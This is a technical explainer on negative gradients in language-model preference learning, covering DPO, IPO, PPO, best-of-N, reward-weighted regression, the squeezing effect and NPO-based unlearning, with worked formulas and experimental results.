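# Negative gradients in preference learning: what happens when a language model is trained to make dispreferred responses less likely

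## What is a negative gradient, and which training methods have one?

Preference learning is a stage of language model training that normally follows pre-training on a very large body of text and fine-tuning on examples of good answers. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a judgement from a person or another model about which is better, and then adjust the model to favour the better kind. Some methods only raise the probability of the better answers. Others also lower the probability of the worse ones, and the part of the training step that lowers it is called the negative gradient.

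Methods with a negative gradient behave quite differently in practice from methods without one, even though raising the probability of one answer always lowers that of some others, since probabilities sum to one. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that methods with a negative gradient generally did better than offline methods without one.

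### Language models, preference pairs and the goal of training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. For each token $i$ in its vocabulary the network outputs a real number $a_i$, the logit, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(a_i)}{\sum_k \exp(a_k)}$$

The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it:

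$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The softmax gives a probability for each token, and multiplying these along each response gives a distribution over all possible responses, which also sums to one. The products are tiny, so researchers work with their logarithms. For example, a 100-token response in which each token has probability one half has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, and the natural logarithm of that is about −69.

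Supervised fine-tuning takes a set of good responses and raises their log-probability by small steps:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that raises this log-probability fastest, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. For a single token, the gradient with respect to the logits is $1 - p$ for the target token and $-p_j$ for every other token $j$, where $p$ and $p_j$ are the tokens' current probabilities. So even purely supervised training lowers the logits of the alternatives, each in proportion to its probability. The term "negative gradient" does not cover this effect, which comes from the softmax's normalisation and applies to good and bad alternatives alike.

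The model produced by supervised fine-tuning usually serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Preference training starts from it, and developers keep a frozen copy to measure how far the trained model has drifted. They collect preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred response $y_l$ ($w$ for "winner", $l$ for "loser"). In the standard recipe, both responses come from the reference model.

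To turn such judgements into something a training algorithm can maximise, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x, y)$ and that the chance of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

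If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 2, its chance is about 88%. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

The usual goal of preference training is then to find a model with high expected reward that stays close to the reference model:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

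The KL divergence here is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained model's own responses, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is penalized for drifting from the reference model. Developers need the penalty because they don't have the true reward. They have a reward model, a network fitted to the preference pairs, which is accurate mainly on text similar to those pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that the penalty also preserves some diversity, whereas a model trained on reward alone might collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

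### One form for several updates

The methods that pursue this goal look unlike one another on paper. For those that learn from pairs, Tajwar and colleagues write the training step in a common form:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, \mathbb{E}\big[\, c_1 \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \; - \; c_2 \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \,\big]$$

The weights $c_1$ and $c_2$ are non-negative and may depend on the pair and on the current state of the model. A method has a negative gradient when $c_2$ is above zero. Because all responses share the same parameters, a step that raises the likelihood of $y_w$ also changes that of $y_l$, and vice versa, so the sign of a coefficient does not determine which responses end up more likely.

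Pref-FT is the simplest case. It is supervised fine-tuning on only the preferred responses, so $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 0$.

"Best-of-N" has two meanings. It can mean drawing N responses to a prompt from a finished model, scoring them with a reward model and returning the top one. This changes no parameters, so there is no gradient. It can also mean training on that top response by supervised fine-tuning, with the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}} \mid x)$. For instance, *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) drew eight summaries of each document, picked a winner by a knockout tournament under a ranking model, and continued fine-tuning on the winners. From here on, "best-of-N" refers to the training method. Only the winner appears in its loss, so $c_1 = 1$ for the winner and $c_2 = 0$ for the other N − 1 responses.

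Reward-weighted regression (RWR) keeps all the responses and weights each by $\exp(r(x, y)/T)$, where the temperature $T$ sets how sharply the weight rises with reward. It fits the common form slightly awkwardly, because every response, even a poor one, takes the role of $y_w$, with $c_1 = \exp(r/T)$. No term has a minus sign, so RWR can make a bad response less likely only by pushing up the others more.

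### The weights in DPO and IPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, starts from the KL-penalised goal above and removes the separate reward model by algebra. The goal has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, \exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

The best model is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the result sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward instead:

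$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences of rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is the implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x, y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, and the DPO loss is the negative log-likelihood of the observed preferences under it:

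$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x, y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The gradient takes two lines. Write $u$ for the difference inside the sigmoid. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(u)$ with respect to $u$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. The reference model is frozen, so its terms vanish on differentiation, and the gradient of $u$ is $\beta\,(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x))$. A step that lowers the loss therefore has

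$$c_1 = c_2 = \beta \, \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x, y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x, y_w)\big)$$

The sigmoid is applied to the implicit reward of the dispreferred response minus that of the preferred one, so it is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly and small when it ranks the pair correctly. At the start of training the model equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has the weight $\beta/2$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the sigmoid drops from 0.5 to about 0.12 when the log-ratio of the preferred response exceeds that of the dispreferred one by 20, and to below 0.01 when the difference is 50. It never reaches zero, so DPO never stops pushing the two responses apart. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without the weight can make the language model degenerate.

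Because $c_1$ and $c_2$ are equal in DPO, every push toward the preferred response comes with an equally weighted push against the dispreferred one. The reference model affects only this weight, not the two directions of the update. It serves as a baseline for measuring how well the model already separates the pair.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) changes the weight and keeps the rest. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed it as an answer to a weakness they saw in DPO. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) summarises their worry: an explicit reward model acts as a source of regularisation, and DPO, having dropped it, may drift towards a model that gives one fixed answer. One can see the danger in the loss, which keeps falling however large the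 difference in implicit reward becomes. IPO replaces the reward in the training goal with the probability that a judge prefers the model's response to one from a fixed comparison model, a quantity that cannot exceed one. The resulting loss is a squared error. With $h$ for the difference between the two log-ratios,

$$h = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2\Big]$$

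and the weights are

$$c_1 = c_2 = 2\Big(\frac{1}{2\tau} - h\Big)$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the model is penalized for drifting from the reference model, as $\beta$ does in DPO. In their small test problems, Tajwar and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.05, which puts the target at 10. Training then continues until the odds of the preferred response against the dispreferred one are about 22,000 times what they were under the reference model. The weight starts at 20 and falls linearly to zero at the target. Beyond the target, the weight is negative. A pair with $h = 12$, for example, has a weight of −4, so the update lowers the probability of the preferred response and raises that of the dispreferred one. IPO therefore satisfies the condition of non-negative weights only for pairs that have not yet reached the target, but it is still fair to call it a method with a negative gradient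 because every pair starts well below the target.

The quantity $h$ is easy to confuse with the margin, $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, but $h$ is this margin minus the reference model's margin. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the reference model favours the dispreferred response by more than IPO's target for $h$, a perfect fit leaves the ranking wrong. With a target of 10 and a starting margin of −15, zero loss means a final margin of −5, so the model still assigns the dispreferred response a higher probability.

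### Reinforcement learning with centred rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older route to the same goal, has no pairs in its final stage. The model being trained generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the score (usually with the KL penalty already subtracted) decides the update. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm, takes the step

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, \bar r(x, y) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

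where $\bar r$ is the reward after normalisation. Developers subtract the average reward of the batch and divide by its standard deviation, because raw scores make the gradient very noisy. Subtracting the average is what brings in the negative gradient. Take four sampled responses with rewards of 7, 8, 9 and 10. With the raw numbers as weights, all four get a push upwards. After normalisation the weights are about −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16, and the update pushes two of the four responses down.

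Centring rewards by subtracting a constant from each does not change the average REINFORCE update, because $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ averages to zero over the model's own responses. This average is the gradient of the total probability, which is always one. Centring does change the update from a finite batch. Raw positive rewards push up even a poorly scoring response, so its probability falls only to the extent that better responses, in this batch or others, are pushed up more. Centred rewards push it down directly. The negative gradient in REINFORCE therefore reduces noise without changing the expected step, but in DPO and IPO it is part of the loss itself.

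Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm most associated with RLHF, has the same structure and adds a brake. It reuses each response for several updates, and so keeps track of the ratio $\rho$ between the response's current probability and its probability when the model generated it. Its objective for a single response is

$$\min\big(\rho \, \bar r, \; \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1 - \varepsilon, 1 + \varepsilon)\, \bar r\big)$$

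For a response with negative $\bar r$, the gradient pushes $\rho$ down until $\rho$ drops below $1 - \varepsilon$, where the gradient becomes zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the gradient stops lowering a sampled response's probability once that probability has fallen by a fifth. This limit, which has no counterpart in DPO, applies until the model generates a fresh batch.

Normalising rewards is not enough to create a negative gradient. RWR's exponential makes every weight positive, even when the normalised reward is negative. With a temperature of 0.1, the value Tajwar and colleagues normally used in their test problems, the same four normalised rewards give weights from roughly 0.00001 for the worst response to more than 100,000 for the best. In effect only the best response counts, much as in best-of-N.

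The table uses the grouping by Tajwar and colleagues and adds the weights from the formulas above. ReST (reinforced self-training) is related to best-of-N and repeats rounds of sampling, filtering by reward and supervised fine-tuning.

| Method | On-policy sampling | Negative gradient | Weight on the gradient of a response's log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | yes | yes | normalised reward, positive or negative |
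| PPO | yes | yes | normalised reward times $\rho$, zero once clipping applies |
| DPO | no | yes | plus or minus $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$ |
| IPO | no | yes | plus or minus $2(1/(2\tau) - h)$ |
| Pref-FT | no | no | 1 for the preferred response, 0 for the other |
| Offline best-of-N | no | no | 1 for the best response, 0 for the rest |
| Offline RWR | no | no | $\exp(r/T)$ |
| Online best-of-N, ReST | yes | no | 1 for the selected responses, 0 for the rest |
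| Online RWR | yes | no | $\exp(r/T)$ |

The two middle columns are independent. DPO and IPO count as offline because people usually run them on a fixed dataset, but their losses also work on pairs built from fresh samples. On-policy sampling doesn't add new human judgements, because a reward model scores the new responses, and in most pipelines that model was trained on the same preference pairs that the offline methods use directly.

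### From unlikelihood training to a common name

Training a language model on what it should not produce is older than DPO. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, had a different problem in view, which was repetition. When their model always chose its most probable next token, 43% of the n-grams (short runs of words) in its continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. They blamed the training objective and added a term to it that penalises particular tokens. For a token $c$ on the list of unwanted candidates, the extra loss is

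$$-\alpha \log\big(1 - p_\theta(c \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The list came from a rule, with no human rating involved. In the version that works token by token, it held the words that had already occurred in the context, apart from the correct next word. In another version the model wrote a continuation first, and the penalty fell on any token that belonged to a repeated n-gram.

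In its common form, the unlikelihood term has the weight $c_2 = \alpha \, p/(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the unwanted token. With $\alpha = 1$, the weight is 9 at a probability of 0.9, 1 at 0.5, and about 0.01 at 0.01, so it shrinks as the token becomes rare. A cruder alternative is to minimise $\log p$ directly, which has a constant weight and no lower bound. Tajwar and colleagues tried this when they added a negative term to best-of-N in a toy problem. Because the loss could fall towards minus infinity, they had to apply the term only to responses whose probability was still above a threshold.

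Welleck and colleagues did not claim the general idea was new. They placed their method in a family that goes back to the structured perceptron of 2002. They also cited He and Glass's "negative training", from the same year as their own paper, which aimed to stop dialogue models from giving generic or malicious replies.

Human preferences came into it in 2023, when three such losses appeared within six months. SLiC-HF and DPO both date from May. Zhao and colleagues wanted to avoid the cost of PPO, which keeps extra reward and value networks in memory and has to generate text inside the training loop. Their loss is a hinge on the margin plus a supervised term:

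$$\max\big(0, \; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{target}} \mid x)$$

The hinge sets both $c_1$ and $c_2$ to 1 while the margin is below $\delta$ and to 0 once it is above. In the experiments $\delta$ was 1, so the hinge term's gradient became zero once the preferred summary was about 2.7 times as likely as the other. The supervised term raises the probability of a good target text whatever the margin. It replaces the KL penalty and doesn't need a second copy of the model. IPO followed in October.

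None of these papers presented the downward push as something to study by itself. Rafailov and colleagues derived it as one half of a gradient they wanted for other reasons, and SLiC-HF argued for its method on grounds of simplicity and computational efficiency. Tajwar and colleagues made the push a category in 2024, whereas the earlier debate had mostly compared reinforcement learning with simpler methods. By their criterion, PPO and DPO both have a negative gradient. RWR lacks one, as does plain supervised fine-tuning, although RWR uses a reward model and can sample on-policy. The category is broad, however. It includes SLiC-HF, whose push stops at a margin of 1, and DPO, whose push never quite stops. A difference in results between a method with a negative gradient and one without therefore need not come from the sign of $c_2$ alone.

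## When one response is pushed down, where does its probability go?

DPO and related methods push one response up and another down in the same step, which makes it hard to see what the downward push does by itself. To isolate its effect, suppose that a training step only lowers the log-probability of one response. The probability this response loses must go to other responses. In a language model, most of it often goes to whichever of these was already most likely, and the rest can lose probability too.

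### The softmax update

Treat each response for now as a single option with its own logit $a_i$ and probability $p_i$, and let $y$ be the target of the push. A step of size $\eta$ that lowers $\log p_y$ is the supervised update with both signs flipped:

$$a_y \leftarrow a_y - \eta\,(1 - p_y), \qquad a_j \leftarrow a_j + \eta\, p_j \quad (j \neq y)$$

Pushing a response down lowers its logit and raises every other logit in proportion to that option's current probability. The most likely of the other responses therefore gets the largest rise, and the softmax exponentiates the difference, so that response gains probability relative to the rest. If the other logits all rose by the same amount, the other responses would share the freed probability in proportion to their current probabilities.

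Suppose four responses have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and training pushes the last one down with a step size of 1. Each new probability is the old one times the exponential of its logit change, divided by the sum of these products for all four responses, which is about 1.544.

| Response | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.71 |
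| B | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.07 |
| D (the target) | 0.05 | −0.95 | 0.01 |

Only A becomes more likely. Its probability rises by about 0.11, of which only about a third comes from D and the rest from B and C. B and C become less likely, even though the update didn't penalise them and raised their logits, because it raised A's logit by more.

A step size of 1 is large, but the result doesn't depend on it. For a small step, the change in a response's probability is proportional to its own logit change minus the average logit change, where the average weights each response by its probability. That average is $\eta\,(\sum_k p_k^2 - p_y)$, so a response other than the target gains only if

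$$p_i > \sum_k p_k^2 - p_y$$

In the example, the threshold is 0.435 − 0.05 = 0.385. A is above it, but B and C are below it, so B and C would lose probability no matter how small the step is.

The same condition implies that the effect is worst when the distribution is peaked and the target is unlikely. The sum of squares is $1/n$ for $n$ equally likely responses and close to 1 when one response has nearly all the probability. The threshold is this sum minus the target's own probability, so it is high when the distribution is peaked and the target is unlikely, and only the leader may be above it. If the step pushes down A instead of D, the threshold is negative and all the others gain, giving about 0.45, 0.36, 0.12 and 0.06 for A to D. If all four start at 0.25, the threshold is zero and the three responses that the step doesn't target rise to about 0.30 each.

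Intuitively, an unlikely target is bad because it has little probability to lose, in D's case at most 0.05. The push on D's logit is still almost at full strength, and the other logits rise in proportion to their own probabilities, however little D loses. So the step mostly moves probability among responses that it was not supposed to affect.

### Ren and Sutherland's account

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls this the squeezing effect and analyses it in logistic regression with many classes, where the input features are fixed and training changes only the last layer. The logits then follow the formulas above, with $\eta$ replaced by the learning rate times the squared length of the feature vector.

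They show that for any starting distribution, the target's probability falls and the most likely of the other classes gains. Their other claims are tendencies. Classes with little probability lose more of it, and in a very peaked distribution every class except the most likely one falls. A less likely target, a higher learning rate and a longer feature vector all make the squeeze stronger.

Ren and Sutherland's toy experiment had 50 classes, five random features and a learning rate of 0.5. When every class started with a probability near 0.02, pushing one down spread its probability evenly over the rest. They then gave the model a more realistic distribution, with most of the probability on classes 5 to 11. Pushing down class 11, the most likely, moved its probability to classes 6, 9 and 10 and left the others almost unchanged. Pushing down class 42, which had a probability of about 0.00001,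 sharply raised class 11 and lowered all the others, including 6, 9 and 10, which had been fairly likely. The pattern was stronger with 1,000 classes, though Ren and Sutherland suspect that a larger effective learning rate may be the reason. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), which proposes limiting such gradients, repeated these cases and also found the most extreme squeezing when the target was already unlikely.

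A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, so pushing down a response means pushing down each of its tokens. At each position, the freed probability goes mostly to the token the model already favoured. Responses that begin differently are affected indirectly, through shared parameters. Ren and Sutherland describe this influence with a similarity term, under which an update on one response affects another more when the model's gradients for the two are more alike. Their analysis assumes that these similarities stay relatively stable during training.

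They then looked for the squeeze in real models, using Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They trained the models on 5,000 preference pairs from either Anthropic-HH, a collection of human judgements on dialogues, or UltraFeedback, another preference dataset. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probability of many kinds of response, including the two in the pair, ChatGPT's rephrasings of each, answers to other questions and scrambled words. None of these ended up more likely during DPO. Rephrasings of the dispreferred response lost probability faster than rephrasings of the preferred one, which fits the similarity term, but these measurements did not show where the lost probability had gone.

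To find where the probability went, Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at each position in a preferred response. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes through the data) of DPO. For comparison, supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred responses themselves from −130 to −90. The model was putting much more probability on tokens it already ranked highest, which need not form a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

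The measurement is consistent with the theory but doesn't isolate the effect of the downward push. Each top choice in the sum is conditioned on the preferred response's words rather than the model's own, so the sum isn't the log-probability of a response the model would write. The sum also rises whenever predictions become more peaked, whatever the cause, and these DPO runs included an upward push on the preferred response. Ren and Sutherland say that the upward push can cancel the downward one where the two responses share preceding text, and they leave the interaction to future work.

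Two further tests are more informative because they change the starting distribution. The first varied the amount of supervised fine-tuning before DPO. After more fine-tuning, which makes the distribution more peaked and the dispreferred responses less likely, the log-probabilities fell faster during DPO, as the theory predicts.

In the second test, Ren and Sutherland made the dispreferred responses likely before pushing them down. They ran supervised fine-tuning on both responses in each pair, then ordinary DPO. The top-choice sum dropped at the start of DPO because the tokens being pushed down were now among the most likely ones. It ended well below its value in the standard pipeline, and other responses lost probability more slowly.

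GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku compared answers to 1,000 test prompts from two versions of the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Before DPO, the version fine-tuned on both responses won 47% of comparisons with the standard version under either judge. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with GPT-3.5 as the judge and 60% with Claude, though with Claude it had won only 52% after two epochs. Both versions still produced some degenerate, repetitive answers, but the standard one did so more often.

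This is decent evidence that squeezing does harm, but the altered pipeline also trained on twice as many responses, which might help by itself. The models were also small for the time. Ren (2025), whose doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* restates the results, calls the application to language models preliminary and notes that the experiments used only medium-sized datasets and models of up to about 3 billion parameters.

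Later work on reinforcement learning uses the same mechanism. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that when a step penalises a token that isn't the model's top choice, the top choice's logit rises the most. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) goes further and argues that negative feedback speeds up an irreversible collapse into a few dominant answers. The formula supports that only in some cases. In the four-response example, pushing down D concentrates the distribution, but pushing down A flattens it. So if a model makes most of its errors with confidence, penalising them would make its distribution less concentrated, at least at first.

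### Why the push doesn't stop by itself

Training can raise a response's log-probability only as far as zero, and the gradient on the response's logit, $1 - p_y$, shrinks to zero as $p_y$ approaches 1. When training lowers the log-probability instead, the gradient has the same magnitude, which grows towards 1 as the response becomes less likely. Log-probability has no lower bound, so training can keep reducing it indefinitely.

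If we repeat the step in the four-response example, D's probability falls to about 0.003 after two steps, which is low enough for most purposes. After five steps, A has about 0.98, D has about 0.00001, and B and C, which began with 0.35 between them, together have about 0.02. D's log-probability has fallen from −3.0 to −11.4, and each further step lowers it by almost 2 more, because D's logit falls by nearly 1 and A's rises by nearly 1.

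The logarithm keeps the push strong even when the token is already rare. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) derives the logit gradient for any smooth loss $f$ that depends on a token's probability $p$, and the push on the token's own logit has size $|f'(p)|\,p\,(1-p)$. For the log-probability, the factor $|f'(p)|\,p$ is exactly 1 for every $p$. For the plain probability it is $p$, so the push against a rare token is tiny. *Beyond the Sampled Token* and *Anchored Policy Optimization* both differentiate the plain probability, so their formulas have an extra factor of $p_y$. This factor makes the push fade as the token becomes rarer, but it doesn't change how the other logits share the rise. The push in unlikelihood training fades for rare tokens in much the same way.

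### Machine unlearning: gradient ascent and NPO

The clearest example of a push that never stops is in machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular training texts, such as private or copyrighted material, without retraining the model from scratch. The usual starting point is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to lower $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ on the unwanted text. There is no preferred response, so $c_1 = 0$ in the notation for preference updates, and $c_2$ stays at 1 throughout training.

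Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that gradient ascent alone improves forgetting for a short while, after which both the forgetting and the model's general ability collapse. One model trained this way endlessly repeated "narr" when asked who the first president of the United States was, although it had not been trained to forget George Washington. The squeezing effect could explain why the output concentrates on very few tokens, but not why the repeated token was "narr", since the original model presumably never favoured it as the start of an answer about Washington. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to how fast gradient ascent moves the parameters away from their starting point. Even when a text is already forgotten, each step still moves the model by a roughly constant amount.

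Their remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), is DPO without the preferred response. Dropping that term and rescaling gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

and its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

$$W_\theta(x, y) = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\beta + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^\beta}$$

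At the start, the trained model and the reference model are identical and the weight is 1, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. As the unwanted text becomes less likely than under the reference model, the weight falls towards zero. It follows the same sigmoid curve as DPO's weight, but depends only on the unwanted text. A smaller $\beta$ makes the weight fall more slowly, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

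The weight slows the drift a great deal. Let $u$ be the drop in the text's log-probability so far. Once $u$ is large, the weight is close to $2e^{-\beta u}$, so each further unit of descent takes $e^\beta$ times as many steps as the one before, and $u$ grows like the logarithm of the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues proved a precise version for logistic regression with two classes, assuming at least as many input dimensions as texts to forget and inputs that are nearly uncorrelated. They showed that the distance the model's logits on the forgotten examples move in $t$ steps grows in proportion to $t$ under gradient ascent and to $\log(1 + ct)$ under NPO, for some constant $c$. The drift under NPO therefore still has no limit, but it is exponentially slower.

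Later papers repeat this explanation with different emphasis. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes NPO's stability to the lower bound on its loss, while *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) attributes it to the adaptive weight. The two are closely connected, since a loss with a lower bound must eventually flatten out as it falls.

The experiments used TOFU, a benchmark with invented biographies of 200 authors and 20 questions about each. The model, Llama-2-7B-chat, first learned about all 200 authors and then had to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Zhang and colleagues measured forgetting with a statistical test that compares the model after unlearning with one that had never seen the forgotten authors. They counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, which is lenient because a high p-value means only that the test found no clear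 difference.

On the 1% task, gradient ascent reached its best score at the sixth update and then deteriorated quickly, so training would have to stop at just the right time. On the 5% task, only the NPO variants scored above 0.05. On the 10% task, only NPO combined with a retain loss scored above 0.05 and kept most of the model's general ability. The retain loss is ordinary supervised training on the text the model should keep. Gradient ascent with the same retain loss still failed, so the retain loss alone can't explain the result.

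NPO does rely on the retain loss, however. On the 10% task, raising the weight of this loss from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and general ability, which surprised Zhang and colleagues. They suspect that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. In one example consistent with this, the model was asked about the occupations of an invented author's parents and named a blacksmith and a midwife instead of the occupational therapist and meteorologist in the biography. Forgetting half of the invented authors required a larger retain weight. The p-value was only about 0.001 with the original setting but rose above 0.05 with a weight of 5. When the model had to forget 90%, a weight of 12 also gave a p-value above 0.05.

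NPO's weight scales the step for a given text without changing its direction, so the freed probability still goes where gradient ascent would have sent it. The weight depends only on how far the text's probability has fallen relative to the reference model, not on how low it is. This matters less in unlearning, where a memorised text tends to be likely at the start. But a dispreferred response that came from people or another model may be very unlikely from the start, and squeezing is worst for such responses. NPO would still start it at the full weight of 1, and DPO would start its pair at the same $\beta/2$ as any other.

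DPO's weight shrinks as the model learns to separate the pair, but Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, a study of models that take both images and text, that it shrinks too slowly. When the model gives the correct ranking an implicit probability of 80% to 99%, the weight is still between 20% and 1% of its maximum. They argue that this is enough for the squeezing to continue on responses from which the model has little left to learn. They therefore add a second weight that depends on the dispreferred response's own log-probability. In their tests on a 72-billion-parameter model, this gave better benchmark scores than plain DPO, though the scores don't show how much of the gain came from less squeezing.

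## Do methods with a negative gradient beat best-of-N and reward-weighted regression?

In many offline comparisons, methods that push some responses down score higher than best-of-N, RWR or Pref-FT on the same data, despite the squeezing effect. Tajwar and colleagues compared the two kinds of method on tasks ranging from a toy problem to real preference data. They found that pushing responses down has a large advantage when good responses are rare under the reference model, and little or none when they are common.

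### A bandit task with a known reward

A bandit task is a decision problem with a single step: the model gives one response and receives one reward. In this version, the prompt is one token from a vocabulary of 100 and the response is a sequence of 10 such tokens. The reward of a response is the average reward of its tokens. For token number $a$, from 0 to 99, Tajwar and colleagues used one of two reward functions:

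$$R_1(a) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{a-70}{10}\right)^2\right), \qquad R_2(a) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{a-20}{10}\right)^2\right)$$

R1 and R2 both have a maximum of 1, R1 at token 70 and R2 at token 20. The reference model's distribution comes from binned samples of a Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails) centred near token 15, so R2 mostly rewards tokens the reference model already produces often. Token 70 is about 12% as likely as token 15, but a response of ten 70s is less than a billionth as likely as one of ten 15s.

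The trained model was a transformer with 0.9 million parameters, which started from the reference distribution. The reference model supplied ten responses to each prompt, and best-of-N, RWR and IPO learned only from these. For IPO, Tajwar and colleagues formed pairs from the ten. A fourth method took the best-of-N loss and added a term that pushes the other nine responses down:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}} \mid x) + \sum_{y_j \neq y_{\text{best}}} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)$$

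This variant comes closest to a controlled test of the negative gradient because it uses the same samples as best-of-N and, like best-of-N, trains the model to make the best one more likely. However, it also learns from the nine responses that best-of-N discards. Tajwar and colleagues tried ten learning rates for each experiment and ran each with five random seeds.

With both reward functions, IPO and best-of-N with the added term reached a higher reward than plain best-of-N and RWR, and they improved faster. Tajwar and colleagues show this comparison only as curves. They say in one passage that the added term closes the gap to IPO and in another that it leaves best-of-N somewhat behind, so it probably accounts for most of the gap but not all. The only offline score they report as a number is 0.82 (with a reported error of 0.04), for IPO trained to convergence on R1.

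Offline best-of-N learns to imitate the best of ten reference responses. By a rough calculation from the formulas above, these responses average a reward of 0.1 to 0.2 on R1, depending on how one treats Cauchy samples that fall outside the range of the vocabulary. A model that imitated them perfectly would score about the same. IPO scored 0.82, so it must have extrapolated beyond the responses in its data. Tokens near 70 are more common in the preferred responses than in the dispreferred ones, and IPO keeps amplifying this difference until the pairs reach its target.

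On R2, the best of ten responses score about 0.4 to 0.6 on average, so imitating them helps more than on R1. Plain best-of-N did better on R2 than on R1 but remained behind IPO. RWR was the best method without a negative gradient on R2, and its gap to IPO was smaller than on R1.

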